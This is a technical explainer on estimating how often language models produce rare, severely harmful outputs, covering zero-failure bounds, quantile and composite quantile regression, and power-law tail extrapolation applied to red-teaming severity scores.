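# Estimating Rates of Rare Harmful AI Outputs with Composite Quantile Regression

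## What is a rare-failure rate, and why is counting failures not enough?

Composite quantile regression is a statistical method for estimating several quantiles of a distribution at once. A quantile is a value with a stated share of the data below it, so 99% of a set of scores fall below the 99th percentile. In AI safety, the method could be used to estimate how often a language model produces a severely harmful output when the available tests are too small to contain one. It might work because moderately bad outputs, which the tests do contain, may carry information about severe ones. Nobody appears to have published an application to scores from red-teaming, which is testing in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour, so the case for the method rests on statistical arguments and related work on language models.

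Suppose a developer samples 10,000 outputs from a model before release. A grader, often another language model, scores each output from 0 to 10 for harmfulness. The developer counts a score of 9 or above as a severe failure, and none of the sampled outputs scores that high. How many of the 50 million outputs the model will produce after release will be severe failures?

### The bound after zero failures

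If each output fails independently with probability $p$, then $n$ outputs all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes a clean result only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 10,000 outputs that gives 3 in 10,000. Medical researchers have used the formula for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report a series of more than about 30 operations without a disaster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI benchmarks. No harmful output in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%.

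For the deployment's 50 million outputs, the bound is consistent with anywhere from zero to 15,000 severe failures. Kaur's calculations show that a test with no failures does little to narrow this range. A model that fails once in 10,000 outputs would still complete 10,000 trials without a failure 36.8% of the time, and a model that fails once in 100,000 would do so 90.5% of the time. In the deployment, those two models would produce about 5,000 and 500 severe failures, respectively.

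The bound falls only in proportion to the number of tests, so getting it down to one in a million takes three million graded outputs with no failures. By Kaur's figures, if a given failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, then 100,000 trials without a failure shift the odds between that rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. Kim, Gu and colleagues also conclude, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, that plain counting takes a prohibitive number of model runs for systems that should work 99.999% of the time.

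The upper bound $3/n$ is also easy to misuse as an estimate. A model with no failures in 10,000 outputs has an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, while a model with one failure in 10,000 has a point estimate of 1 in 10,000. Comparing these numbers directly makes the model with the worse record look better. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns medical decision makers against mixing bounds and estimates in this way.

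OpenAI's published figures show this problem in real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares results on the company's curated tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, with rates in ChatGPT conversations. On the extremism test, four successive GPT-5-series models all had an unsafe rate of 0%. In production, their rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 cases per 100,000 assistant turns, and the newest model's rate was more than twenty times the oldest's. Even at 4.6 per 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 turns would contain no cases about 63% of the time. The paper acknowledges that its own remedy, replaying real conversations with the new model, has the same limitation for rarer failures, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear among 1 million simulated ones.

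### What the rate is a rate of

Some definitions are needed before going further. A *severity score* $Y$ is a number attached to a model output, higher meaning more harmful. The *critical level* $c$ is the score at or above which an output counts as a severe failure. The *failure rate* is the probability that an output reaches the critical level when prompts come from a stated distribution:

$$p = P(Y \ge c)$$

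The expected number of severe failures in $N$ outputs is then $N \times p$.

The stated distribution matters as much as the model does. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, define a failure rate in this way for behaviours such as runaway response length, and treat it as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together. Their prompts come from an artificial random generator, and they warn readers against taking the resulting probabilities as rates in deployment. The zero-failure bound has the same restriction. A clean result on test prompts places no limit on failures among real users' prompts unless something links the two, because the failures could all sit in a region that the test almost never visits. When Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than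 three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. (Real queries of that kind are mostly innocent, so the comparison leaves open how well the benchmarks match actual attacks.)

The number of failures also depends on the critical level. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies an estimated failure probability by query volume, as above, under three definitions of failure. The strict definition counts only harmful outputs, the medium one adds any non-refusal, and the broad one adds gibberish. Non-refusals alone made up 14.14% of outputs for Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, and gibberish made up 6.10% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. At deployment volumes, failures this common far outnumber the rare events that the strict definition counts.

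Even with the distribution and the critical level fixed, people use "failure rate" for three different quantities. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the probability that a fixed prompt produces the behaviour its *elicitation probability*. The first quantity is the rate per output, which is the average elicitation probability over prompts. The second is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability passes some threshold. The third is the chance of at least one failure in $N$ outputs, which is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$ for prompts with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, each sampled once.

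In a hypothetical example, Model A fails half the time on one prompt in every 1,000 and never on the rest, while Model B fails once in every 2,000 outputs on every prompt.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per output | 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Share of prompts with elicitation probability above 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 outputs, new random prompt each time | 39% | 39% |
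| The same for 10,000 outputs | 99.3% | 99.3% |

A developer who looked only for prompts that fail routinely would find something to fix in Model A and nothing in Model B, though users would encounter failures equally often with both. Jones and colleagues saw the Model B pattern in practice, where the chance of at least one failure can be high even when no individual prompt has a high elicitation probability. They also used elicitation probabilities to forecast failures at larger scale.

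Published safety documents do mix these quantities up. Kaur points to the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reports four flagged cases in a set of 328 prompts, or 1.2% of prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the total number of bad responses. It reports only that about half of the sampled responses were bad in one of the four cases, which means two or three out of five. If a single bad response was enough to flag a prompt, each of the other three cases could have had one to five. The total is then between 5 and 18, and the rate per output is between 0.3% and 1.1%. From here on, "failure rate" means the rate per output.

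### Quantiles and exceedances are one curve

Counting failures records only whether each output failed. Two evaluations of 10,000 outputs might each find no severe failures, even though the highest score is 3 in one and forty outputs score between 8 and 9 in the other. The zero-failure bound is 3 in 10,000 for both, but few people would be equally comfortable with both models.

To use the scores themselves, sort them from lowest to highest and plot each score against the share of scores at or below it. Read in one direction, the plot answers "what share of outputs stays at or below a score of 6?" Read in the other, it answers "which score has 99% of outputs at or below it?" The answer to the latter is the quantile function,

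$$Q(\tau) = \inf\{y : P(Y \le y) \ge \tau\}$$

where the *quantile level* $\tau$ is a share between 0 and 1. If $Q(0.99) = 6$, then 1% of outputs score above 6. That 1% is an exceedance probability, and it contains the same information as the quantile.

So estimating a failure rate means finding the quantile level $\tau^*$ at which the curve reaches the critical score. If $Q(\tau^*) = 9$, the failure rate is $1 - \tau^*$, so a curve that reaches 9 at $\tau^* = 0.99999$ means one severe failure per 100,000 outputs. (This is exact for a continuous score. If a grader gives only whole numbers, the curve is a staircase, and we have to be careful to count the outputs that score exactly 9.) As the plot shows, with 10,000 outputs and no severe failures, the observed curve ends before it reaches 9, and the rest has to come from something other than the data.

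### The check loss

Sorting is the obvious way to find a quantile, but there is another way that carries over to regression. It uses the *check loss*, an asymmetric version of absolute error:

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\})$$

Here $u$ is the observed score minus the guess. The penalty is $\tau$ for a guess one unit too low and $1-\tau$ for a guess one unit too high. At $\tau = 0.75$, the penalty for guessing too low is three times the penalty for guessing too high by the same amount. Koenker uses this case in *Quantile Regression* to show that the best guess is the 75th percentile.

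Three scores, 2, 3 and 8, are enough to see it work. The table gives the total loss for each candidate guess.

| Guess | Total loss at τ = 0.5 | Total loss at τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.50 | 5.25 |
| 3 | **3.00** | 4.00 |
| 8 | 5.50 | **2.75** |

At $\tau = 0.5$ the loss is smallest at 3, the median. At $\tau = 0.75$ it is smallest at 8. Raising the guess slightly adds $1-\tau$ per unit to the loss for every score below the guess and subtracts $\tau$ per unit for every score above it. The two effects cancel when a share $\tau$ of the scores lies below the guess. With $\tau = 0.75$ and a guess between 3 and 8, the two scores below add 0.5 per unit and the one score above subtracts 0.75, so the loss keeps falling until the guess reaches 8.

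With these three scores, the minimiser for any level above two thirds is 8, the largest score. With 10,000 scores, every level above 0.9999 gives the highest score in the sample. Minimising the check loss therefore never produces a quantile higher than the score of the worst output observed.

### Adding prompt features

Severity depends on the prompt, and an evaluator normally knows a good deal about each prompt: its language, its length, its topic, whether it wraps the request in role play. Sorting stops being useful once such features enter, Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, points out, because there is no longer a single list to sort. Minimising still works. Ordinary quantile regression, which Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, writes the quantile as a linear function of the features $x$ and picks the coefficients with the smallest total check loss:

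$$Q(\tau \mid x) = x^\top \beta(\tau), \qquad \hat\beta(\tau) = \arg\min_\beta \sum_{i=1}^n \rho_\tau\!\left(y_i - x_i^\top \beta\right)$$

If the model has an intercept, roughly a fraction $\tau$ of the observations fall below the fitted surface. If the only feature is yes-or-no, such as role play, the fit gives the sample quantile of each group.

The coefficients can differ between quantile levels, which makes the method useful for safety work. For example, role play might barely change the median severity but raise the 99th percentile by three points, and a regression on the average would show little of that increase. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, 2005) cites a similar pattern in real data on American birthweights, where smoking and a lack of prenatal care are associated with much larger reductions at the low quantiles than at the central ones.

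This flexibility leaves little data for estimating extreme quantiles. A separate fit at the 99th percentile of 10,000 outputs has only about 100 observations above it from which to estimate every coefficient. Composite quantile regression reduces this problem by sharing some coefficients across several quantile levels.

### How far up the data reach

How far a level $\tau$ is into the tail depends on the sample size $n$ and can be measured by $n(1-\tau)$, the expected number of observations above the level. An *intermediate level* is high but has many observations above it, and an *extreme level* has few or none. In the formal theory, $\tau$ approaches 1 as the sample grows, and the level is intermediate if $n(1-\tau)$ grows without limit and extreme if it converges to a fixed number. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016) suggest 30 observations as a working boundary in *Extremal Quantile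 Regression*, a survey that shares its title with the 2005 paper. Both works treat the lower tail, so the definitions here are the mirror image of theirs. For 10,000 outputs, the boundary is at $\tau = 0.997$, and the expected number of observations above the level is 1 at $\tau = 0.9999$ and 0.1 at $\tau = 0.99999$.

The distinction also affects the error bars. At intermediate levels, the estimated quantile is approximately normally distributed around the true one, so the usual confidence intervals make sense. At extreme levels, its distribution is generally lopsided, and Chernozhukov and colleagues find that normal approximations work badly.

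Extrapolating from an intermediate level to an extreme one requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Statisticians summarize this shape with one number, the *tail index* $\xi$, which measures how slowly the probability of exceeding a threshold shrinks as the threshold rises.

- When $\xi > 0$ the tail is heavy. Personal wealth is the standard example, and the exceedance probability falls roughly like $y^{-1/\xi}$.
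- When $\xi = 0$ it falls about as fast as an exponential, or faster, with no fixed upper limit. Adult height is close to this.
- When $\xi < 0$ there is a maximum. Someone who turns up at random for a bus that leaves every ten minutes never waits longer than ten.

Response length, one of the behaviours that Eshra and colleagues measured, shows how much this number matters. If 1% of responses run past 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the critical level is 10,000, the failure rate depends on the shape of the tail. With a power-law tail and $\xi = 0.5$, doubling the threshold divides the exceedance probability by four, so the failure rate is 1 in 400. If lengths follow an exponential distribution, the rate is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. If the system cuts every response off just after 5,000 tokens, the rate is zero. These three distributions have the same 99th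 percentile, but in 50 million outputs they give 125,000, 5,000 and zero severe failures, respectively.

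## How does composite quantile regression pool information across quantile levels?

To share coefficients across levels, composite quantile regression assumes that role play, say, adds the same number of points to the severity score at the 95th percentile as at the 99th. The fitted surfaces are then parallel and differ only in height. The simplest model with this property is

$$Y = x^\top \beta + \varepsilon$$

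where the noise $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution for every prompt. The score's quantile at level $\tau$ is then $b_\tau + x^\top\beta$, where $b_\tau$ is the $\tau$-quantile of the noise.

### One slope, several intercepts

For levels $\tau_1 < \dots < \tau_K$, the method picks $K$ intercepts and one vector of slopes to minimise the sum of all the check losses:

$$(\hat b_1, \dots, \hat b_K, \hat\beta) = \arg\min_{b_1,\dots,b_K,\,\beta} \sum_{k=1}^K \sum_{i=1}^n \rho_{\tau_k}\!\left(y_i - b_k - x_i^\top \beta\right)$$

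With five levels and ten prompt features, separate regressions would estimate 55 numbers, while the composite fit estimates 15. Sharing parameters with levels that have more data is meant to make the estimates at a sparse level more precise, which is called *borrowed strength*. The drawback of the composite fit is that it estimates only one effect per feature. If role play adds 0.8 points at the 95th percentile and 3 points at the 99th, the composite estimate will fall somewhere between those values and be wrong at both levels.

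The check loss is made of straight lines, so a linear-programming solver can do the minimising. Split each residual into an amount above the surface, $u_{ik}$, and an amount below it, $v_{ik}$, neither of them negative. The problem becomes

$$\min \sum_{k,i} \left[\tau_k u_{ik} + (1-\tau_k) v_{ik}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i = b_k + x_i^\top\beta + u_{ik} - v_{ik}$$

For 10,000 outputs and five levels, that is 50,000 equations. *Sparse Composite Quantile Regression in Ultrahigh Dimensions With Tuning Parameter Calibration* reports that this approach scales badly when there are very many features, and uses the structure of the composite loss instead. A safety evaluation with a few dozen features should not have that problem.

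At the solution, roughly a share $\tau_k$ of the outputs lies below surface $k$, as in ordinary quantile regression. Let $m_i$ be the number of surfaces that output $i$ scores above, from 0 to $K$. The slopes are chosen so that $m_i$ is uncorrelated with the features. Role-play outputs, for instance, then score above as many surfaces on average as other outputs do. An output affects the slopes only through its features and $m_i$.

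### From Hogg's note to Zou and Yuan

The idea is about thirty years older than the name "composite quantile regression". In *Regression Quantiles*, Bassett and Koenker (1978) suggested estimators built from regression quantiles that would come close to least squares when the noise is normal. In *weighted quantile regression fitting*, a manual page for his statistical software, Koenker credits the version with free intercepts and a common slope to Bob Hogg, who proposed it to him in a 1979 note. Koenker worked out its large-sample behaviour in *A note on L-estimates for linear models* (1984) and compared it with running each quantile regression separately and averaging the slopes. Koenker and Portnoy (1986) developed a general theory for such averages in *L-Estimation for Linear Models*.

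Zou and Yuan (2008), in *Composite Quantile Regression and the Oracle Model Selection Theory*, gave the method its present name and put equal weight on every level. They had no interest in tails as such. They wanted slope estimates that still work when the noise has infinite variance, where least squares breaks down, and that lose little when the noise is well behaved. In large samples, they show, the variance of the slopes is proportional to

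$$V = \frac{\sum_{k,l} \min(\tau_k,\tau_l)\,\bigl(1-\max(\tau_k,\tau_l)\bigr)}{\left(\sum_k f(b_{\tau_k})\right)^2}$$

where $f$ is the density of the noise. The corresponding factor for least squares is the noise variance $\sigma^2$. As the number of equally spaced levels grows, $V$ approaches $1/\bigl(12\,(E[f(\varepsilon)])^2\bigr)$, so the efficiency of the composite fit relative to least squares approaches

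$$\delta = 12\,\sigma^2 \left(E[f(\varepsilon)]\right)^2$$

An efficiency of 0.7 means that the composite fit needs 10,000 outputs to match what least squares does with 7,000. Zou and Yuan's best-known result is that $\delta$ always exceeds 0.7026, and the proof is short enough to check. Jensen's inequality gives $E[f(\varepsilon)] \ge \exp(E[\log f(\varepsilon)])$. The average of $\log f$ is also at least the average of $\log g$, where $g$ is the normal density with the same mean and variance, and that second average equals $-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \tfrac12$. Together:

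$$E[f(\varepsilon)] > \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi e\,\sigma^2}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta > \frac{12}{2\pi e} = \frac{6}{e\pi} \approx 0.7026$$

The argument is valid, but the bound is loose. The first inequality is tight only for a uniform density and the second only for a normal one, so no distribution comes close to equality in both. Zou and Yuan describe the figure as conservative. Hodges and Lehmann found the true minimum, 0.864, in 1956 for a rank test whose efficiency follows the same formula. A density shaped like an upside-down parabola attains it.

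The method does better than that for common distributions, with a relative efficiency of 0.955 for normal noise, 1.5 for double-exponential noise and 1.9 for a heavy-tailed t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Zou and Yuan also ran simulations with 100 training observations in which both methods used only the three predictors that affected the outcome. The composite fit had a slightly larger average error than least squares under normal noise (0.085 against 0.079) and a smaller error under the t-distribution (0.060 against 0.082). Under Cauchy noise, whose variance is infinite, the error was 0.134 for the composite fit and 2,788 for least squares.

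Less of this carries over to rare failures than the robustness to heavy tails might suggest. The 0.7026 bound assumes finite variance and equally spaced levels across the whole distribution, in the limit of infinitely many levels. In practice, Zou and Yuan recommend 19 levels, from 5% to 95% in steps of 5%. *Composite Lp-quantile regression, near quantile regression and the oracle model selection theory* (2025) likewise finds that the efficiency at 19 levels is practically the same as in the limit. But someone estimating the rate of severe failures would normally want levels from 95% upward, and 95% is the highest of the 19.

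Least squares is also a fairly weak benchmark when the noise is far from normal. *Optimal convex $M$-estimation via score matching* (2024) compares the equal-weight composite fit, again in the limit of many levels, with the best convex loss function for each noise distribution. The composite fit is never more efficient, and apart from degenerate cases it is equally efficient only for logistic noise. For some distributions, its relative efficiency is arbitrarily close to zero.

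### Nineteen levels are not nineteen data sets

The composite loss has $K \times n$ terms, which makes it tempting to think that pooling multiplies the data by $K$. Every output enters all $K$ check losses, however, and the same accident of sampling disturbs all of them. Consider two levels $\tau < \tau'$ and ask whether a given output's noise falls below each of the two quantiles. Anything below the lower quantile is also below the higher one, so the probability of being below both is $\tau$, and the covariance of the two yes-or-no answers is

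$$\tau - \tau\tau' = \tau(1-\tau') = \min(\tau,\tau')\,\bigl(1-\max(\tau,\tau')\bigr)$$

This is the term in the numerator of $V$. Whether an output exceeds the 95th percentile has a correlation of 0.89 with whether it exceeds the 96th, and still 0.44 with whether it exceeds the 99th. In a sample of 10,000 outputs, about 500 lie above the 95th percentile, 400 above the 96th, and so on down to 100 above the 99th. The counts at the five levels add up to about 1,500 exceedances, but these come from only about 500 different outputs.

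Using the same level $K$ times in the formula gives the same variance as using it once, as it should, because the numerator and the denominator both grow by a factor of $K^2$.

Bradic, Fan and Wang (2009), in *Penalized Composite Quasi-Likelihood for Ultrahigh-Dimensional Variable Selection*, tabulate how adding quantile levels improves efficiency. With normal noise, a regression on the median alone has 63% of the efficiency of maximum likelihood, the best achievable when the noise distribution is known. Using nineteen equally weighted levels raises this to 94%, a gain equivalent to having about 50% more data.

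Adding levels can reduce efficiency. With double-exponential noise, the median alone is fully efficient, while three equally weighted levels reach 84% efficiency and nine reach 82%. Bradic and colleagues therefore weight each level by $w_k$ in the composite loss, choosing the weights to minimise the variance. With double-exponential noise, the median gets all the weight. With nine levels and a right-skewed gamma distribution, the 10th percentile gets 0.56 of the weight and the 90th gets 0.05, because the density is high on the left and low on the right. With 29 levels on the same distribution, the best non-negative weights reach 85% of the efficiency of maximum likelihood, compared with 51% for equal weights.

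In the gamma example, the upper tail provides little information about slopes. A quantile level contributes information in proportion to the density of the data there, and the density falls in the upper tail.

### The intercepts gain nothing

A failure rate depends on the height of the curve as well as its slopes. The intercepts determine that height, and pooling does very little to improve their estimates. In Zou and Yuan's proof, once the features are centred, the large-sample problem splits into one piece for each intercept and one for the shared slopes. The intercept at 0.99 therefore has variance $\tau(1-\tau)/\bigl(n f(b_\tau)^2\bigr)$, the same as in a separate regression at 0.99.

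The intercepts also contain no information about levels outside the fit, so pooling alone does not extrapolate to a rarer level. Each intercept is a free number, and the composite loss does not connect $b_{0.95}$ and $b_{0.99}$ to $b_{0.9999}$, except that the last cannot be lower than the others. Adding 0.99999 to the list of levels does not help. With 10,000 outputs, its intercept goes to the largest residual, for the same reason that the check loss never gave a quantile above the worst observed score.

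Composite quantile regression can also share information between kinds of prompt. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 outputs come from role-play prompts. That group alone has an expected 0.5 observations above its 99.9th percentile. If role play shifts all the upper quantiles by the same amount, the composite fit can subtract that shift and pool all 10,000 residuals, with an expected 10 above the 99.9th percentile. The resulting estimate for role play may exceed every role-play score in the sample. This helps the developer estimate the 1-in-1,000 level for a small group, but the aim is to estimate rates of 1 in 100,000 or lower.

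Extrapolating beyond the fitted quantile levels requires a formula that links their intercepts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues provide one in *Quantile Index Regression*, but they warn that a version that estimates the curve freely, without assuming its shape, may not support extrapolation.

### Pooling in the upper tail

A common slope from the 5th percentile to the 95th is a strong assumption for harmfulness scores. *Optimally Combined Estimation for Tail Quantile Regression* (Wang and Wang, 2016) assumes only that the slopes become constant near the top of the distribution, and it pools only intermediate quantile levels.

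The tail index $\xi$ then determines how much each level is worth. In a tail with index $\xi$, the density at the $\tau$-quantile is proportional to $(1-\tau)^{1+\xi}$. Putting this into the variance formula, with a weight for each level, gives

$$V(w) \propto \frac{\sum_{k,l} w_k w_l \min(\tau_k,\tau_l)\bigl(1-\max(\tau_k,\tau_l)\bigr)}{\left(\sum_k w_k (1-\tau_k)^{1+\xi}\right)^2}$$

For the quantile levels 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, equal weights are 81% as efficient as the best possible weights when $\xi = 0$, 52% when $\xi = 0.5$ and 33% when $\xi = 1$. Equal weighting therefore loses more efficiency as the tail gets heavier.

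Comparing pooling with not pooling at all is more informative. For $\xi = 0.5$, the densities at the five levels are proportional to $(1-\tau)^{1.5}$, which gives 11.18, 8.00, 5.20, 2.83 and 1.00 after multiplying by 1,000. Precision, the inverse of the variance, is the squared weighted sum of densities, divided by the weighted sum of covariances.

- With equal weights, the densities add up to 28.20 and the 25 covariances to 0.5275, so the precision is $28.20^2/0.5275 \approx 1{,}508$.
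- With the 0.95 level alone, it is $11.18^2/(0.95 \times 0.05) \approx 2{,}632$.
- With the best weights, it is about 2,924.

An ordinary quantile regression at 0.95 reaches 90% of the optimal efficiency. Adding the four higher levels with equal weights lowers this to 52%, so the evaluator would need about 75% more outputs to get the same precision.

The table lists the best weights, scaled to add up to 1. The last column gives the total weight that applies to an output lying between that row's quantile level and the next. This total is how strongly such an output pulls on the slopes, up to a constant that is the same for every output.

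| Level | Density (scaled) | Best weight | Pull of an output just above this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11.18 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| 0.96 | 8.00 | −0.34 | 2.61 |
| 0.97 | 5.20 | −0.39 | 2.22 |
| 0.98 | 2.83 | −0.48 | 1.74 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.74 | 1.00 |

Only the least extreme level has a positive weight. In a heavy tail, a very high score is mostly due to chance and gives little information about whether the prompt's features raised it by a point or two, so the best estimator reduces an output's influence on the estimate as its score rises. With equal weights, influence instead grows with the score, and an output above all five quantile surfaces has five times as much influence as one above only the first.

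Negative weights make the composite loss non-convex, so a solver may stop at the wrong minimum. Bradic and colleagues get around this by starting from a convex fit and taking a single corrective step. Another option, which Koenker studied in 1984, is to fit the slopes separately and average them. This avoids the problem altogether and can reach the same precision. In this example, the best weighted average is 1.26 times the slope at 0.95, minus between 0.03 and 0.10 times each of the other slopes. Both methods use weights that depend on $\xi$, which the evaluator has to estimate first. If the weights must be non-negative, the best choice for any $\xi \ge 0$ is to put all the weight on 0.95, which is ordinary quantile regression at that level.

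The same formula covers other tails. All figures are percentages of the best achievable efficiency with these five levels.

| Tail index | Equal weights | 0.95 alone | 0.99 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = −0.5 | 92% | 72% | 70% |
| ξ = 0 | 81% | 100% | 19% |
| ξ = 0.5 | 52% | 90% | 3% |
| ξ = 1 | 33% | 77% | 0.6% |

The last column shows why pooling looks attractive. At $\xi = 0.5$, pooling with equal weights increases precision about fifteenfold over a regression at 0.99 alone. Nearly all of this gain comes from the lower levels. With a common slope, the slope at 0.95 is also the slope at 0.99, so it would be simpler to fit only the 0.95 level.

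Equal weights perform better in the first row, where the tail has an upper limit. The break-even point is around $\xi = -0.25$. A bounded tail may matter for severity scores that run from 0 to 10, though a limit on the scale does not determine how the tail behaves at the quantile levels used in the fit.

These comparisons are about slopes, and they assume that outputs are independent and that the slope is the same at every level in the fit. If the slope is the same, a lower level is always attractive because it reduces the variance. At $\xi = 0.5$, moving a single regression from 0.95 to 0.90 would cut the variance by another factor of four, provided the same tail formula holds that far down. But the lower the level, the less plausible it is that ordinary outputs respond to role play in the same way as bad ones. An evaluator can test whether the slope is the same across the levels that have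 data, as Wang and Wang did with rainfall records.

### Why tail shape needs several levels

If one well-chosen level is nearly enough for the slopes, why fit several? Because one level cannot reveal the shape of the tail. Suppose the noise quantiles above some level follow a generalized Pareto form, a standard model for exceedances over a threshold, with a location $\mu$, a scale $s$ and the tail index:

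$$b_\tau = \mu + s\,\frac{(1-\tau)^{-\xi} - 1}{\xi}$$

The family has three unknown parameters, $\mu$, $s$ and $\xi$, and each quantile puts one restriction on them. Two quantiles cannot determine $\xi$, because any value of $\xi$ fits them exactly with a suitable choice of $\mu$ and $s$. Zhang and colleagues prove that quantiles at three distinct levels are necessary and sufficient to determine all three parameters in this family.

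Three levels whose exceedance probabilities halve each time make the arithmetic easy. Take 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. The location and the scale cancel out of the ratio of the gaps:

$$\frac{b_{0.99} - b_{0.98}}{b_{0.98} - b_{0.96}} = 2^{\xi}$$

If the three quantiles are 5, 6 and 7, the gaps are equal and $\xi = 0$, which corresponds to an exponential-like tail. If the top quantile is 7.4 instead, the ratio of the gaps is 1.4 and $\xi$ is about 0.5, which corresponds to a heavy tail. If it is 6.7, the ratio is 0.7 and $\xi$ is about −0.5. The top quantile, at level 0.99, therefore strongly affects $\xi$, even though it added almost nothing to the slope estimate in a heavy tail.

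With 10,000 independent outputs and a true $\xi$ of 0, the estimate from these three quantiles has a standard error of about 0.18, so a 95% interval runs roughly from −0.35 (a tail with an upper limit) to 0.35 (a heavy tail). Three levels are the minimum, and they discard much of the information in the data. A maximum-likelihood fit of the same model to all 400 or so scores above the 96th percentile would have a standard error of about 0.05. A composite fit can recover some of that lost precision by using more levels, provided its weights suit the tail.

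## How do fitted quantiles become an estimate of a rare-failure rate?

A composite fit produces a curve that stops at its highest fitted level, perhaps the 99th percentile, while severe failures may start at the 99.998th. Two main methods extend the curve. The first assumes that the top of the distribution follows a power law and extends the fitted quantiles accordingly. The second, quantile index regression, assumes a formula for the whole upper curve from the start and uses the composite fit to estimate its parameters.

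### Extending the curve with a power law

In a heavy tail, making an output $r$ times rarer multiplies its score by $r^\xi$. With $\xi = 0.5$, the score that one output in 10,000 exceeds is ten times the score that one in 100 exceeds. To get from an intermediate level $\tau$ to an extreme level $\tau^*$, multiply by the matching factor:

$$Q(\tau^*) = Q(\tau)\left(\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau^*}\right)^{\xi}$$

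Ishay Weissman proposed this extrapolation in 1978. It needs one fitted quantile and an estimate of $\xi$, which can come from applying the same formula to two levels that have data. For example, if the 95th percentile is 2 and the 99th is 4.47, the score grows by a factor of 2.236 as exceedances become five times rarer, so $\xi = \log 2.236 / \log 5 = 0.5$. The generalized Pareto form needed three levels, but two are enough here because a power law has no separate location parameter. The lack of this parameter causes a problem discussed below.

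Using more of the data gives a steadier estimate. If the tail is an exact power law above a threshold $u$, the logarithm of (score ÷ threshold) averages $\xi$ among the scores above it. Bruce Hill's 1975 estimator is just that average over the $k$ exceedances:

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{Y_i}{u}$$

Once severity depends on prompt features there is no single list of top scores to average. Wang, Li and He (2012), in *Estimation of high conditional quantiles for heavy-tailed distributions*, put fitted quantiles in their place. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2022), in *Hydrological post-processing for predicting extreme quantiles*, set out the steps:

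1. Fit separate quantile regressions at a closely spaced run of high levels, leaving out the very highest.
2. For a given set of features, compute the fitted quantile at each level. These play the part of the top scores in a sample of prompts with exactly those features.
3. Average the logs of their ratios to the lowest one, as in Hill's formula. This gives a value of $\xi$ for those features.
4. Average these values over all observations to get one pooled $\xi$, and extrapolate from the lowest of the fitted levels.

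The estimate is noisy if the number of exceedances $k$ is small, but a large $k$ includes scores from below the region where the power law holds. Wang and colleagues recommend $k = 4.5\,n^{1/3}$. For 10,000 outputs, this gives $k = 96$, so the fitted levels would run from about 0.990 to 0.9997.

That requires many regressions, and the highest of them rest on very few scores. In *High-Dimensional Extreme Quantile Regression*, Tang, Wang and Li (2024) instead use a small fixed number of intermediate levels, with a weight for each. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replace the regressions with a composite fit in *Estimation for Extreme Conditional Quantiles of Functional Quantile Regression*. Their predictor is an entire curve rather than a few numbers, but a safety evaluator would want to follow the same sequence, fitting a composite quantile regression and then extrapolating from its output.

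Extrapolation helps when tails are heavy. Tang and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations with 32 features and power-law noise ($\xi = 0.5$), then estimated the 99.9th percentile, which only about one observation should exceed. The mean squared relative error was 0.70 for a penalised quantile regression at that level, 0.20 for the method of Wang and colleagues and 0.15 for their own. Tyralis and Papacharalampous tried the method on river flow in 180 American basins, fitting on two years of daily records. At the 97th percentile, the method agreed with ordinary quantile regression. At the 99.99th, ordinary quantile regression gave much lower values. In one basin they plotted, these were almost the same as its values for the 99.9th, because there was too little data to distinguish the two levels.

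### From a critical level to a rate

A developer usually knows the critical level $c$ and wants the rate. Setting $Q(\tau^*) = c$ in the extrapolation formula and solving for $1-\tau^*$ gives

$$\hat p = (1-\tau)\left(\frac{Q(\tau)}{c}\right)^{1/\xi}$$

Insurers use the same formula for very large claims, and R Documentation's *Weissman estimator of small exceedance probabilities and large return periods* describes a ready-made implementation.

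Take 10,000 independent scores on a scale with no upper limit, all from the same distribution. The 95th percentile is 2, Hill's estimate of $\xi$ from the 500 scores above it is 0.5, and an output counts as a severe failure at 100. Then

$$\hat p = 0.05 \times \left(\frac{2}{100}\right)^{2} = 0.00002$$

or 2 in 100,000. The sample would probably contain no severe failure at all, since the expected number is 0.2. Its highest score would typically be around 50. The zero-failure bound for the same sample is 30 in 100,000, so the extrapolated estimate is fifteen times lower (though one is an upper bound and the other a point estimate).

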